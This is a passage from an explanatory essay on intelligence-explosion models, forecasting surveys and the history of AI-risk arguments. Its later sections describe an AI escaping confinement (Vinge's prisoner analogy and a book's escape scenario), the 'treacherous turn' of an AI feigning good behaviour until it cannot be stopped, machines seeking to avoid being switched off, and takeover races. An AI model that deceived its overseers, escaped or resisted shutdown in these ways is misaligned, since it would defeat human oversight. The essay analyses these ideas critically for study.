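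The estimates vary so much partly because software progress is hard to measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They collect estimates of yearly progress ranging from 1.5-fold, for training small models, to tenfold, for all software techniques together. If research effort triples every year, which is close to the recent growth in staff and chips, r is about 0.4 on the lowest estimate and 2.1 on the highest.

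The time the first doubling takes matters as well as r. If there were enough AI researchers to complete it in one week, software could become 32 times as efficient in 31 weeks even with r at 0.5, because the first five doublings would take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks. Later doublings would take longer still. If a 32-fold gain were enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, superintelligence would arrive even though progress was already slowing.

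### Experiments, chips and factories

The calculation leaves out experiments, which researchers need to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments, and only 10% on the final training of its models. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments, thinking infinitely fast would only double their pace. Machines might instead use their extra thinking to design better experiments and run fewer of them. Economists have tried to measure how far researchers' thinking can substitute for experiments in AI, but the results so far are inconclusive.

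Training also causes delay. If r is 2 in the example, the fifth doubling takes three months, and the sixth would have to take less time than developers now need to train a leading model. Progress could continue without a new model, for example through better ways to prompt an existing one or give it tools. But a transition to superintelligence within hours or days looks unlikely, as Forethought concludes.

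If software progress stalls, AI could still improve hardware. Forethought's three types of intelligence explosion differ in how much of the supply chain AI has to take over before progress accelerates.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay in the loop | Chance of acceleration | Possible increase in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | Months, to train a model | 50% | 10^12 |
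| AI-technology | Software and the design of chips and chip-making tools | Many months, to print enough new chips | 75% | 10^18 |
| Full-stack | All of these, plus the building of factories and chips | Years, to build a factory | 90% | 10^23 |

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought describe the numbers as very rough, and the percentages don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. The chance of acceleration increases further down the table because hardware research has produced about five doublings of performance per dollar for each doubling of effort, and because robots could build more and better robots.

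The type of explosion affects whether superintelligence and economic acceleration arrive together. A software explosion needs no new factories, so superintelligence could appear while industry had hardly changed. A full-stack explosion requires robots to expand mines, power stations and chip plants, so industrial growth would speed up well before the most capable machines arrived. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, a software explosion stops after a thousandfold gain and further gains have to wait for hardware, so significantly superhuman AI comes only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

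### Has the loop begun?

A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR also tried to measure the loop as it works now, with human researchers still involved. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and computing power stayed fixed. It would if the product of three quantities exceeded 1.

- The return to research, which is r.
- The percentage rise in effective research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1%.
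- The percentage rise in AI capabilities when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

In the worked example, AI did all the research and effort rose in proportion to software efficiency, so the product of the last two quantities was 1 and only r mattered. When people still do much of the work, better AI raises research effort by less, and even an r of 2 may not be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of this feedback using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little supervision),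 roughly 60% of the required gain.

The estimate is rough, and people can misjudge how much a tool speeds up their work. It also averages over a period in which the effect was growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but they don't rule one out in the near future.

Fast progress alone would not show that the loop has closed, because companies are also adding people and machines. The leading laboratories roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2023 to 2025, and the total supply of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year. METR's guess that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic is also compatible with the result, because a new tool can make everyone faster once without making each later improvement come sooner than the last.

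Even if the product rose above 1, the acceleration might be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, training as a whole can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to help most where people can easily check whether a change worked.

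### An explosion in too few abilities

The loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow capability from the broad capabilities that affect economic output. Software engineering and parts of mathematics have answers that a machine can check quickly, so AI might improve rapidly in those fields and slowly in management, medicine or diplomacy. Algorithms would then become more efficient at an accelerating rate, but economic growth might not change much.

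This would be an intelligence explosion that, at least for a time, produced neither superintelligence nor economic acceleration. The AI would excel in too few domains to be superintelligent, so this would not be a case of superintelligence without a singularity. Someone who watched only the pace of AI research could easily conclude that superintelligence and economic acceleration had both arrived.

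Chalmers had anticipated the problem in 2010, calling it "correlation obstacles". He defined a self-amplifying capacity as one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be such a capacity. An explosion in programming matters to most people only if it brings other abilities with it, and he left open how far it would. He thought an indirect connection might be stronger, because a superb programmer who is bad at diplomacy might still be able to build a system that is good at it. If so, a narrow explosion would eventually become a broad one. That could take a long time in fields where there is little training data and success is hard to check.

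### Would one project race ahead?

In a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an intelligence explosion would be concentrated in a single project. Yudkowsky thought one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected many companies and machines to improve together by buying and copying one another's advances, so the whole economy would speed up and no project would get very far ahead.

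Hanson illustrated his doubts with an imaginary company, UberTool, which claims to have found a small set of tools that can improve one another faster than the rest of the world can improve its own. Most investors would be sceptical, because a company usually gains more from other people's inventions than from its own. He compared UberTool with the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The tools were influential, but the laboratory did not outgrow the industry around it.

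Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better screen or mouse left the engineers' brains unchanged and so helped only slightly with the next invention. An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would improve the mind doing the designing. He also pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to the brains of our ape-like ancestors enormously changed what the species could do. A few insights into the design of minds might have a similar effect. Hanson thought that ability depends mostly on a vast store of knowledge and specialised methods, which no single project could assemble.

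Modern AI gives both of them some support. The success of a few general training methods fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But those methods need huge amounts of human writing and computing power, and several companies have used them to build comparable models, which fits the opposing view.

If Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence could exist in one company's data centre before economic statistics showed anything unusual. He expected this gap to be short, because he thought such a machine could soon develop powerful technology. Even a short gap is unlikely if Hanson is right, because machine ability and economic output would rise together. The first superintelligence would then appear in an economy already growing very fast.

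### Slow diffusion

The world might also be slow to use what a superintelligence produces. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people often confuse progress in AI methods with progress in useful products, and both with adoption. Adoption depends on how quickly people, companies and institutions can change. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades too.

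They were arguing against the view of AI as a potentially superintelligent agent, so their examples are technologies that people had to learn to use. A superintelligence would remove some of those causes of delay. It could design the new factory itself, or advise a new company that had no old methods to give up. Competitors would then have to change quickly or lose customers.

Other delays have little to do with intelligence. Suppose a new medicine takes five years of research and seven years of clinical trials. A superintelligence that finished the research in a day would bring the medicine to patients after seven years instead of twelve. To do much better, it would have to persuade regulators to accept shorter trials or find another way to prove the medicine was safe. If many industries were like this, a superintelligence might raise growth to, say, 6% a year for two decades. That would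 be an extraordinary boom, but far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

The length of the delay therefore depends on facts that the definition of superintelligence does not specify. A superintelligence that is cheap to copy, thinks quickly and can build and run its own companies would probably bring runaway change soon after it arrived. It might not do so if it cost a billion dollars a day to run or had to submit every proposal to a committee.

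### Deliberate restraint

Chalmers thought that if something prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be that people or machines could continue but chose not to, or stopped others from continuing. If governments ban superintelligence before anyone builds one, neither superintelligence nor a singularity arrives. To get superintelligence without a singularity, people would have to build the machine and then limit what it does, for example by letting it diagnose diseases but not design other AI systems.

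Chalmers considered AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought it might be a useful first step and that any intelligence explosion involving it would be limited. But he did not expect all AI to stay like this, because someone would probably build more autonomous systems eventually, if only by emulating a human brain.

AI+ systems might also not try to create better machines. People could design them without any inclination to do so, or the systems might conclude, like the selfish machine Good imagined in 1962, that better machines would not be in their interest. A believer in the singularity might reply that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better AI would be enough to start the explosion. Chalmers thought this might be correct if that machine came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it.

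Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent the creation of AI or AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. The same reasoning applies once superintelligence exists, since a government that kept it out of weapons research and AI design would risk falling behind one that did not, unless it had a large lead or could check what its rivals were doing.

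## Do surveys and forecasting questions measure one event or two?

Models of takeoff leave open whether superintelligence would bring rapid change. Several groups have asked experts and forecasters what they expect. Their answers can be scored only if someone sets resolution criteria, which state what would decide the question. Forecasting websites need these criteria because their users earn points for accuracy, but surveys can omit them because they record what people believe without scoring it.

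### What researchers expect after machines can do every task

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences four times, asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The later surveys use essentially the same definition. The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This definition sets a higher bar than human-level AI, because a machine that only matched people would not meet it.

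Some respondents instead estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The table gives the years in which the average probability reaches 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
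|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026. Only about 10% of those invited replied. The survey's authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these conferences.

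In the first three surveys, AI Impacts also asked some respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and to estimate what would follow. These are the median answers. (Portfolio does not report any for the fourth survey.)

| What follows high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
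| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

AI that is vastly better than humans at everything is close to the definition of superintelligence, and explosive technological progress is a version of the acceleration claim. In every survey, the median respondent considered explosive progress more likely than vastly superior AI.

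Suppose one person gave both of the 2023 answers for thirty years, an 80% chance of explosive progress and a 60% chance of vastly superior AI. Even if they thought such AI would always bring explosive progress, they would have to give at least a 20% chance to explosive progress without it, so the two events are separate forecasts for this person.

The medians do not show that any particular researcher thinks this way. In 2023, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions, and about 300 people answered each question, so the two medians may come from different people. But the pattern fits the growth models in which many copied workers speed up technology without becoming more capable.

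Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved fourteen years earlier, but their answers about what would happen after it arrived hardly changed.

AI Impacts also described Good's feedback loop and asked how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in all three surveys was "about even", or 41–60%. This question is more precise than one about "explosive" progress because it specifies a rate and a deadline. Scoring it would still require an agreed measure of the pace of technology, and none exists.

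An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. It set a lower bar for high-level machine intelligence, which only had to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years later. They thus dated the two separately, as Kurzweil did with human-level AI and his singularity.

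### Every task by 2047, but every job by 2116

The forecasts put full automation of labour much later than high-level machine intelligence, which is odd because jobs are made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans operations and cuts. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 results "full of contradictions".

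Different people answered the two questions, so respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. But if the groups were similar, as random selection should ensure, the wording moved the date by 69 years. That is more than three times the 19-year shift in the date for high-level machine intelligence across all four surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

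- Only the people who estimated a date for high-level machine intelligence received an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
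- People may associate jobs, more than tasks, with physical work.
- Some may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The 2016 estimates of when the job of AI researcher would be automated are especially relevant to the intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues report medians of 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. Yet the estimate for machines that could do *every* task was only 45 years. Someone asking when machines might be able to carry out Good's loop could therefore take either 2061 or a date after 2095 from the same survey.

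Even rewording a question in a way that makes no logical difference can change the forecast date. In 2023, half the respondents estimated the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of happening, and half estimated the probability that it would happen by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

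An easier milestone does not always produce an earlier forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 that required machines to do only "every or almost every task" that people can do now. That should be easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, but the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as in 2016 and 2022. Any single date from these surveys is therefore weak evidence of when something will happen. The comparison between vastly superior AI and explosive progress is also sensitive to wording, though chance is unlikely to explain a result that stayed stable over three surveys.

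### What counts as general AI or superintelligence on a forecasting site?

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question about when developers will announce the first general AI system. Longterm Wiki lists four requirements.

1. The system must pass a very hard Turing test.
2. It must have general robotic abilities, such as assembling a 1:8 scale model of a 1970s Ferrari.
3. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it must answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject and average at least 90%.
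4. On APPS, a test of programming, it must solve at least 90% of problems at the first attempt.

The last two requirements are easy to check. The others are more open to dispute because someone has to choose the judges for a Turing test and decide what is equivalent to building the car. Manifold, where people bet play money on similar questions, accepts three kinds of evidence for a general AI system: a demonstration, a credible statement by its developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. People could still dispute an answer reached under these rules. On one small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's author would not consider the system that satisfied Metaculus' question real general AI.

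In late October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was June 2033. By July 2026, it had moved to October 2032. The median for a "weakly general" system, which has to meet a lower standard, was then August 2028.

Metaculus also has questions about the time between general AI and superintelligence. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asked how long the first superintelligent AI would take to follow weak general AI. The median was 42 months in November 2024 and about 33 months in late October 2025, when the middle half of the forecast ran from nine months to eleven years. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that the wait would be more than fifty years. A similar question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is about a superintelligent "oracle", a system that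 answers questions. Its median in late October 2025 was 21 months, about a year less than for a superintelligent AI in general.

These forecasts are much shorter than the researchers' estimates. In 2023 the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of vastly superior AI within two years of high-level machine intelligence. The contrast is even sharper because high-level machine intelligence requires machines to beat people at every task, so it should be much closer to superintelligence than weak general AI is. Metaculus users appear to expect a faster takeoff than the surveyed researchers do, although the questions are too different to show by how much.

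Adding the Metaculus medians puts superintelligence in May 2031, thirty-three months after August 2028 and more than a year before the first general AI system. This order need not reflect a mistake by the forecasters, since medians from separate questions do not generally add up, and these come from different months and partly different people. The requirement to build a model car might also delay general AI until after machines had surpassed experts at intellectual work. But estimating how long a takeoff would last requires choosing a starting point, and that choice can even change the order of the milestones.

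### Settling the question by vote

Manifold tried another solution in a market on whether six months or less would pass between general AI and superintelligence. Users voted each month on whether weak general AI existed, without being given a definition of general intelligence. The market would use the dates when users collectively declared that each kind of machine had arrived.

A poll removes the need for a list of tests that may turn out to be too easy. But it measures when people change their minds, which may be long before or after the machine appears. If users are slow to accept that general AI exists and then quickly accept that superintelligence does, the market could record a hard takeoff even if the machines improved gradually.

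Experts also disagree about what already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews in early October 2026. About 22% of them thought general AI already existed, 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively, and 6% thought superintelligence existed. The researchers were presumably judging much the same systems. A question that relied on expert opinion would have different answers today depending on which experts it used.

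### The AI Futures Project's milestones

*AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, marks four main milestones on the path to superintelligence. In the scenario, AI agents lead to a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027.

1. A superhuman coder can do the programming work of the best engineers at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply.
2. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all the intellectual work in AI research.
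3. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at that research than any person.
4. An artificial superintelligence is far better than the best people at every kind of intellectual work.

The whole sequence takes about nine months, from March to December 2027. The project estimated that people working without AI would need about 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third, and about 95 more to reach the fourth. The sequence is fast because each milestone speeds up AI research enough to outweigh the extra work needed to reach the next.

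Intermediate milestones make a forecast easier to test. If no superhuman coder exists by the predicted date, critics can question the later steps without waiting for them. An AI company could compare a coding system with its own engineers, while there is no obvious test for being better than people at everything. But all four milestones describe what machines can do, so none of them tests the acceleration claim.

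The group also forecasts an intelligence explosion in 2027, most recently in a November 2026 update listed in the bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion needs its own criterion, such as a minimum rate of software progress with no increase in staff or chips. Without one, the quarter of Cybernews respondents who thought AI was already improving itself might say it had begun before 2027.

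### Asking about the economy separately

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the institute's survey from April and May of that year. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

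That is much later than October 2032, the Metaculus median for general AI. Part of the difference probably comes from the definition. The institute requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system could pass tests of knowledge and programming but still fail at many occupations.

The panel also forecasts the use of AI. Portfolio reports that experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with the public's median estimate of 10%. Researchers could score these forecasts by surveying workers, without deciding whether any machine was generally intelligent. But the question measures adoption, so even a correct forecast would not settle the acceleration claim.

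A study led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve comes closer to testing the link between the two ideas. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that Karger's team surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and estimated economic growth in each case.

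Participants expected slow progress to add almost nothing to growth, and moderate progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. They expected substantially higher growth in the rapid scenario, which leads to something like general AI, but Klement reports that only AI industry insiders expected more than 4% a year. These are typical answers, so some individuals will have expected more. Still, most participants could imagine very capable machines in an economy growing far more slowly than the 30% a year that would count as explosive.

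The result is limited because the rapid scenario stops short of superintelligence and because growth might take longer than a few years to respond. But the design is better than a single question about AI progress, because it can reveal when people who expect the same AI progress disagree about the economy.

### Which claims have questions that can be scored?

Metaculus and Manifold have questions on the superintelligence claim, but scoring them will take judgement, as will scoring Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030.

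The acceleration claim is easier to score if it is about economic growth. A forecasting platform could ask whether world output will grow by at least 30% in any year before 2050, name the organisation whose figures it would use, and exclude recoveries from a war or pandemic. There is no such figure to check for a forecast of explosive technological progress, or for Kurzweil's forecast that human life will be irreversibly transformed by 2045.

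None of these surveys and questions directly tests the unpredictability claim. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 69% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would often surprise people. But a machine can surprise people without making the world unpredictable, just as a chess player can make a surprising move without changing who is likely to win. A better test would be for a platform to ask many forecasters the same kinds of questions each year about the following five years. If even the best forecasters eventually did no better than chance, that would support the claim.

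Large errors alone would not make progress unpredictable, because people may be able to correct them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI with the eighteen months of progress that followed. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Although progress surprised most people, Todd found that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

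Suppose a platform asks when "the singularity" will happen and resolves the question when a superintelligence appears. This would not test the acceleration claim, because the question would resolve even if the economy kept growing at 3% a year. It would also stay open if human-level machines doubled world output every year but no superintelligence appeared.

To test both claims, the platform would need to ask separately about superintelligence and explosive growth, and then about growth with and without superintelligence. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance by 2050. The same forecaster gives explosive growth by then a 40% chance if superintelligence arrives and a 2% chance if it does not, which makes 21% overall. A second forecaster also gives superintelligence 50%, but considers explosive growth certain if it arrives and impossible otherwise. Both would give the same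 answer to the question about "the singularity", though only the second thinks the question is about a single event.

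## How did joining the two ideas change the arguments about AI risk?

People worried about losing control of machines before anyone forecast a technological singularity. In the mid-1940s, according to *Mocking AI Panic*, newspapers warned that "the controlled monster", a room-sized vacuum-tube computer, could rapidly become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Later writers shared this worry and added claims about speed, which changed what they thought people should do about it.

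### Losing control without a singularity

Alan Turing raised the subject in radio talks for the BBC. In one he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" In another, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control eventually, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This is the superintelligence claim with a fairly quick takeoff. Turing did not describe machines that design better machines, or a world in which technology as a whole speeds up.

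Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, thought machines could be dangerous even without superhuman minds. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time. But machines already worked much faster than people, and some could learn. A draughts program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People might be able to work out why such a machine did something, but only long after it had finished.

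Wiener thought disaster would happen only if people gave a machine a purpose that differed from what they wanted and could not intervene in time. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because the factory makes a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, a machine trained on war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

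Neither failure depends on the acceleration claim or the superintelligence claim. Wiener was concerned that a machine could operate faster than the people supervising it, which can happen while technology advances at its usual pace. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has often quoted Wiener's sentence about purpose, so this older argument has influenced AI safety directly, independently of Vinge.

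### What Vinge's forecast added

Vinge complained in 1993 that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Four arguments about risk grew out of the combined forecast.

| Argument | What it says | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
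| A decisive moment | One event settles whether people keep control of the future | Superintelligence, or machines that can together overpower people |
| No time for correction | People cannot learn from a first mistake and try again | Superintelligence, and in its original form a fast takeoff |
| The advantage of being first | Whoever builds superintelligence first can dominate everyone else | Superintelligence, and progress that is fast compared with the leader's head start |
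| Solving the problem beforehand | People must know how to make superintelligence safe before it exists | Superintelligence that people cannot correct afterwards |

Some of these arguments require progress to accelerate, but only in AI. A laboratory could lose control of an AI system even if the world economy had grown at 3% a year until then.

A person could accept the combined forecast without seeing it as a warning. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to drive a very rapid singularity, and he welcomed it. He wrote that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". If superintelligent beings exterminated people, he argued, they would have reasons so compelling that anyone who became equally intelligent would agree. He considered it dangerous to impose goals on an AI, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out for itself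 what was right.

In the same discussion, Bostrom commented that he saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. If intelligence and goals can vary independently like this, making a machine more intelligent does not make it kinder, and the forecast becomes a warning. Yudkowsky came to agree a few years later, and because he had already accepted the forecast, this change of view made him afraid.

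### One decisive moment

Vinge thought the event that set off the singularity might surprise even the researchers responsible, who believed they were only "tweaking some parameters". The world might be unrecognisable a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He considered human extinction possible, though perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Minds of about human ability would still be useful in the new world, and its rulers might build them as components, each devoted to a single task to a degree that people would consider insane.

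Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each hour for the masters would give the prisoner about 114 years to plan an escape. The argument works even if the machine is only weakly superhuman, meaning that its only advantage is speed.

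The argument is weaker than the number makes it seem, because thinking for a long time does not by itself free the prisoner. The prisoner still depends on what the masters let in and out, and they could close the connection. The argument is more convincing if the masters want something from the prisoner, such as designs they cannot fully check, because each useful answer is also a chance to influence them.

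Vinge also considered building rules into the machine. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Wiener had noticed a similar tension when he compared machines to slaves, whom their owners want to be both intelligent and obedient, and Vinge added that competition would push people to choose intelligence.

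In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold of intelligence. In 2014, Bostrom compared humanity's position relative to a superintelligence with that of gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on gorillas. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI treat the building of a superintelligence as the decisive moment. They argue that one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it.

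Their book also shows that a decisive event could happen without an intelligence explosion. In its illustrative scenario, an AI escapes from its developer but at first avoids creating a more intelligent successor, because it cannot be sure the successor would share its goals. It gains power by other means. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the acceleration claim, but on machines being able to defeat all human resistance and people being unable to reverse that defeat.

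In 1998, Michael Nielsen questioned whether intelligence leads to domination. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly occupy different niches. Vinge agreed that people and superhumans might live side by side, but worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay in human territory. Bostrom later argued more generally that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to take control.

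That answer assumes a machine that pursues a goal as far as it can. Goertzel objected in 2015 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had treated the dangers of reward-maximising AI as dangers of AI in general. A system that develops in close contact with its surroundings, without one fixed goal, might behave differently. But developers often train AI systems to get high scores, so the objection is reassuring only if those systems do not act like maximisers.

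### No time to correct mistakes

Engineering normally depends on learning from failures that people survive. Designers made aeroplanes safer by studying crashes, each of which left most of the world unharmed. Similarly, when Wiener's factory owner goes bankrupt, other owners can learn from his mistake. But Vinge described "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which would leave nobody in a position to learn.

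This argument originally depended on a fast takeoff. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that if AI went from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, people might notice nothing unusual before they had lost. A government that needed two years to recognise a problem and pass a law could respond and then revise its response four times during a ten-year takeoff, but in a three-day takeoff it could rely only on measures already in place.

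Bostrom also described the "treacherous turn", a mechanism that does not depend on speed. A machine with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it, and to act on its goals only once they cannot. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence that the machine was safe. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a related comparison with space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs in space. Developers can likewise test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but the tests must predict what it will do when it is strong enough.

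A slow takeoff would reduce the risk much less in this version of the argument, because people could spend the extra years collecting misleading evidence. It would still give them time to develop ways of detecting hidden goals and to study any clumsy attempts at deception by weaker systems. The newer argument therefore depends on the superintelligence claim and an assumption about hidden goals, whereas Vinge's depended on both superintelligence and acceleration.

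### The advantage of being first

Vinge thought governments could not stop the singularity even if they all feared it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In his 1998 replies he imagined two countries with secret programmes to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for ever. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

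Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate the whole world. Whether a lead is that large depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its closest rival. If the ability of AI systems doubles every two years, the leader's systems are 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Bostrom expected progress to speed up once machines did much of the work of improving themselves, so he thought the leader might gain a decisive advantage even if the takeoff was not fast.

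Sandberg had already listed what domination would require in his 1998 comment.

- No other technology can stop the new one, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is so far ahead that it can prevent anyone else from developing a similar technology.
- The owner can detect such attempts.
- The owner is clearly willing to use its power, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

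Nuclear weapons did not meet these conditions. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but could not keep other countries from developing them. Sandberg expected the same with superintelligence, because rivals and early prototypes would exist long before the finished machine. This is a good reason to doubt that a country could dominate the world with a lead of a few months, but it is less reassuring if the superintelligence can find hidden laboratories and disable them without a war.

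The first-mover argument thus depends on both superintelligence and fast progress, but belief in the argument is enough to start a race. In Vinge's scenario, both countries are *convinced* that victory goes to the first, and they would take the same risks if they were wrong.

The belief can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Someone who trusts nobody with superintelligence will conclude that everyone should stop, but someone who trusts themselves more than their rivals will conclude that they should hurry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is direct testimony of Yudkowsky's influence, but it comes from one participant, who may have been teasing a critic.

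### Solving the problem beforehand

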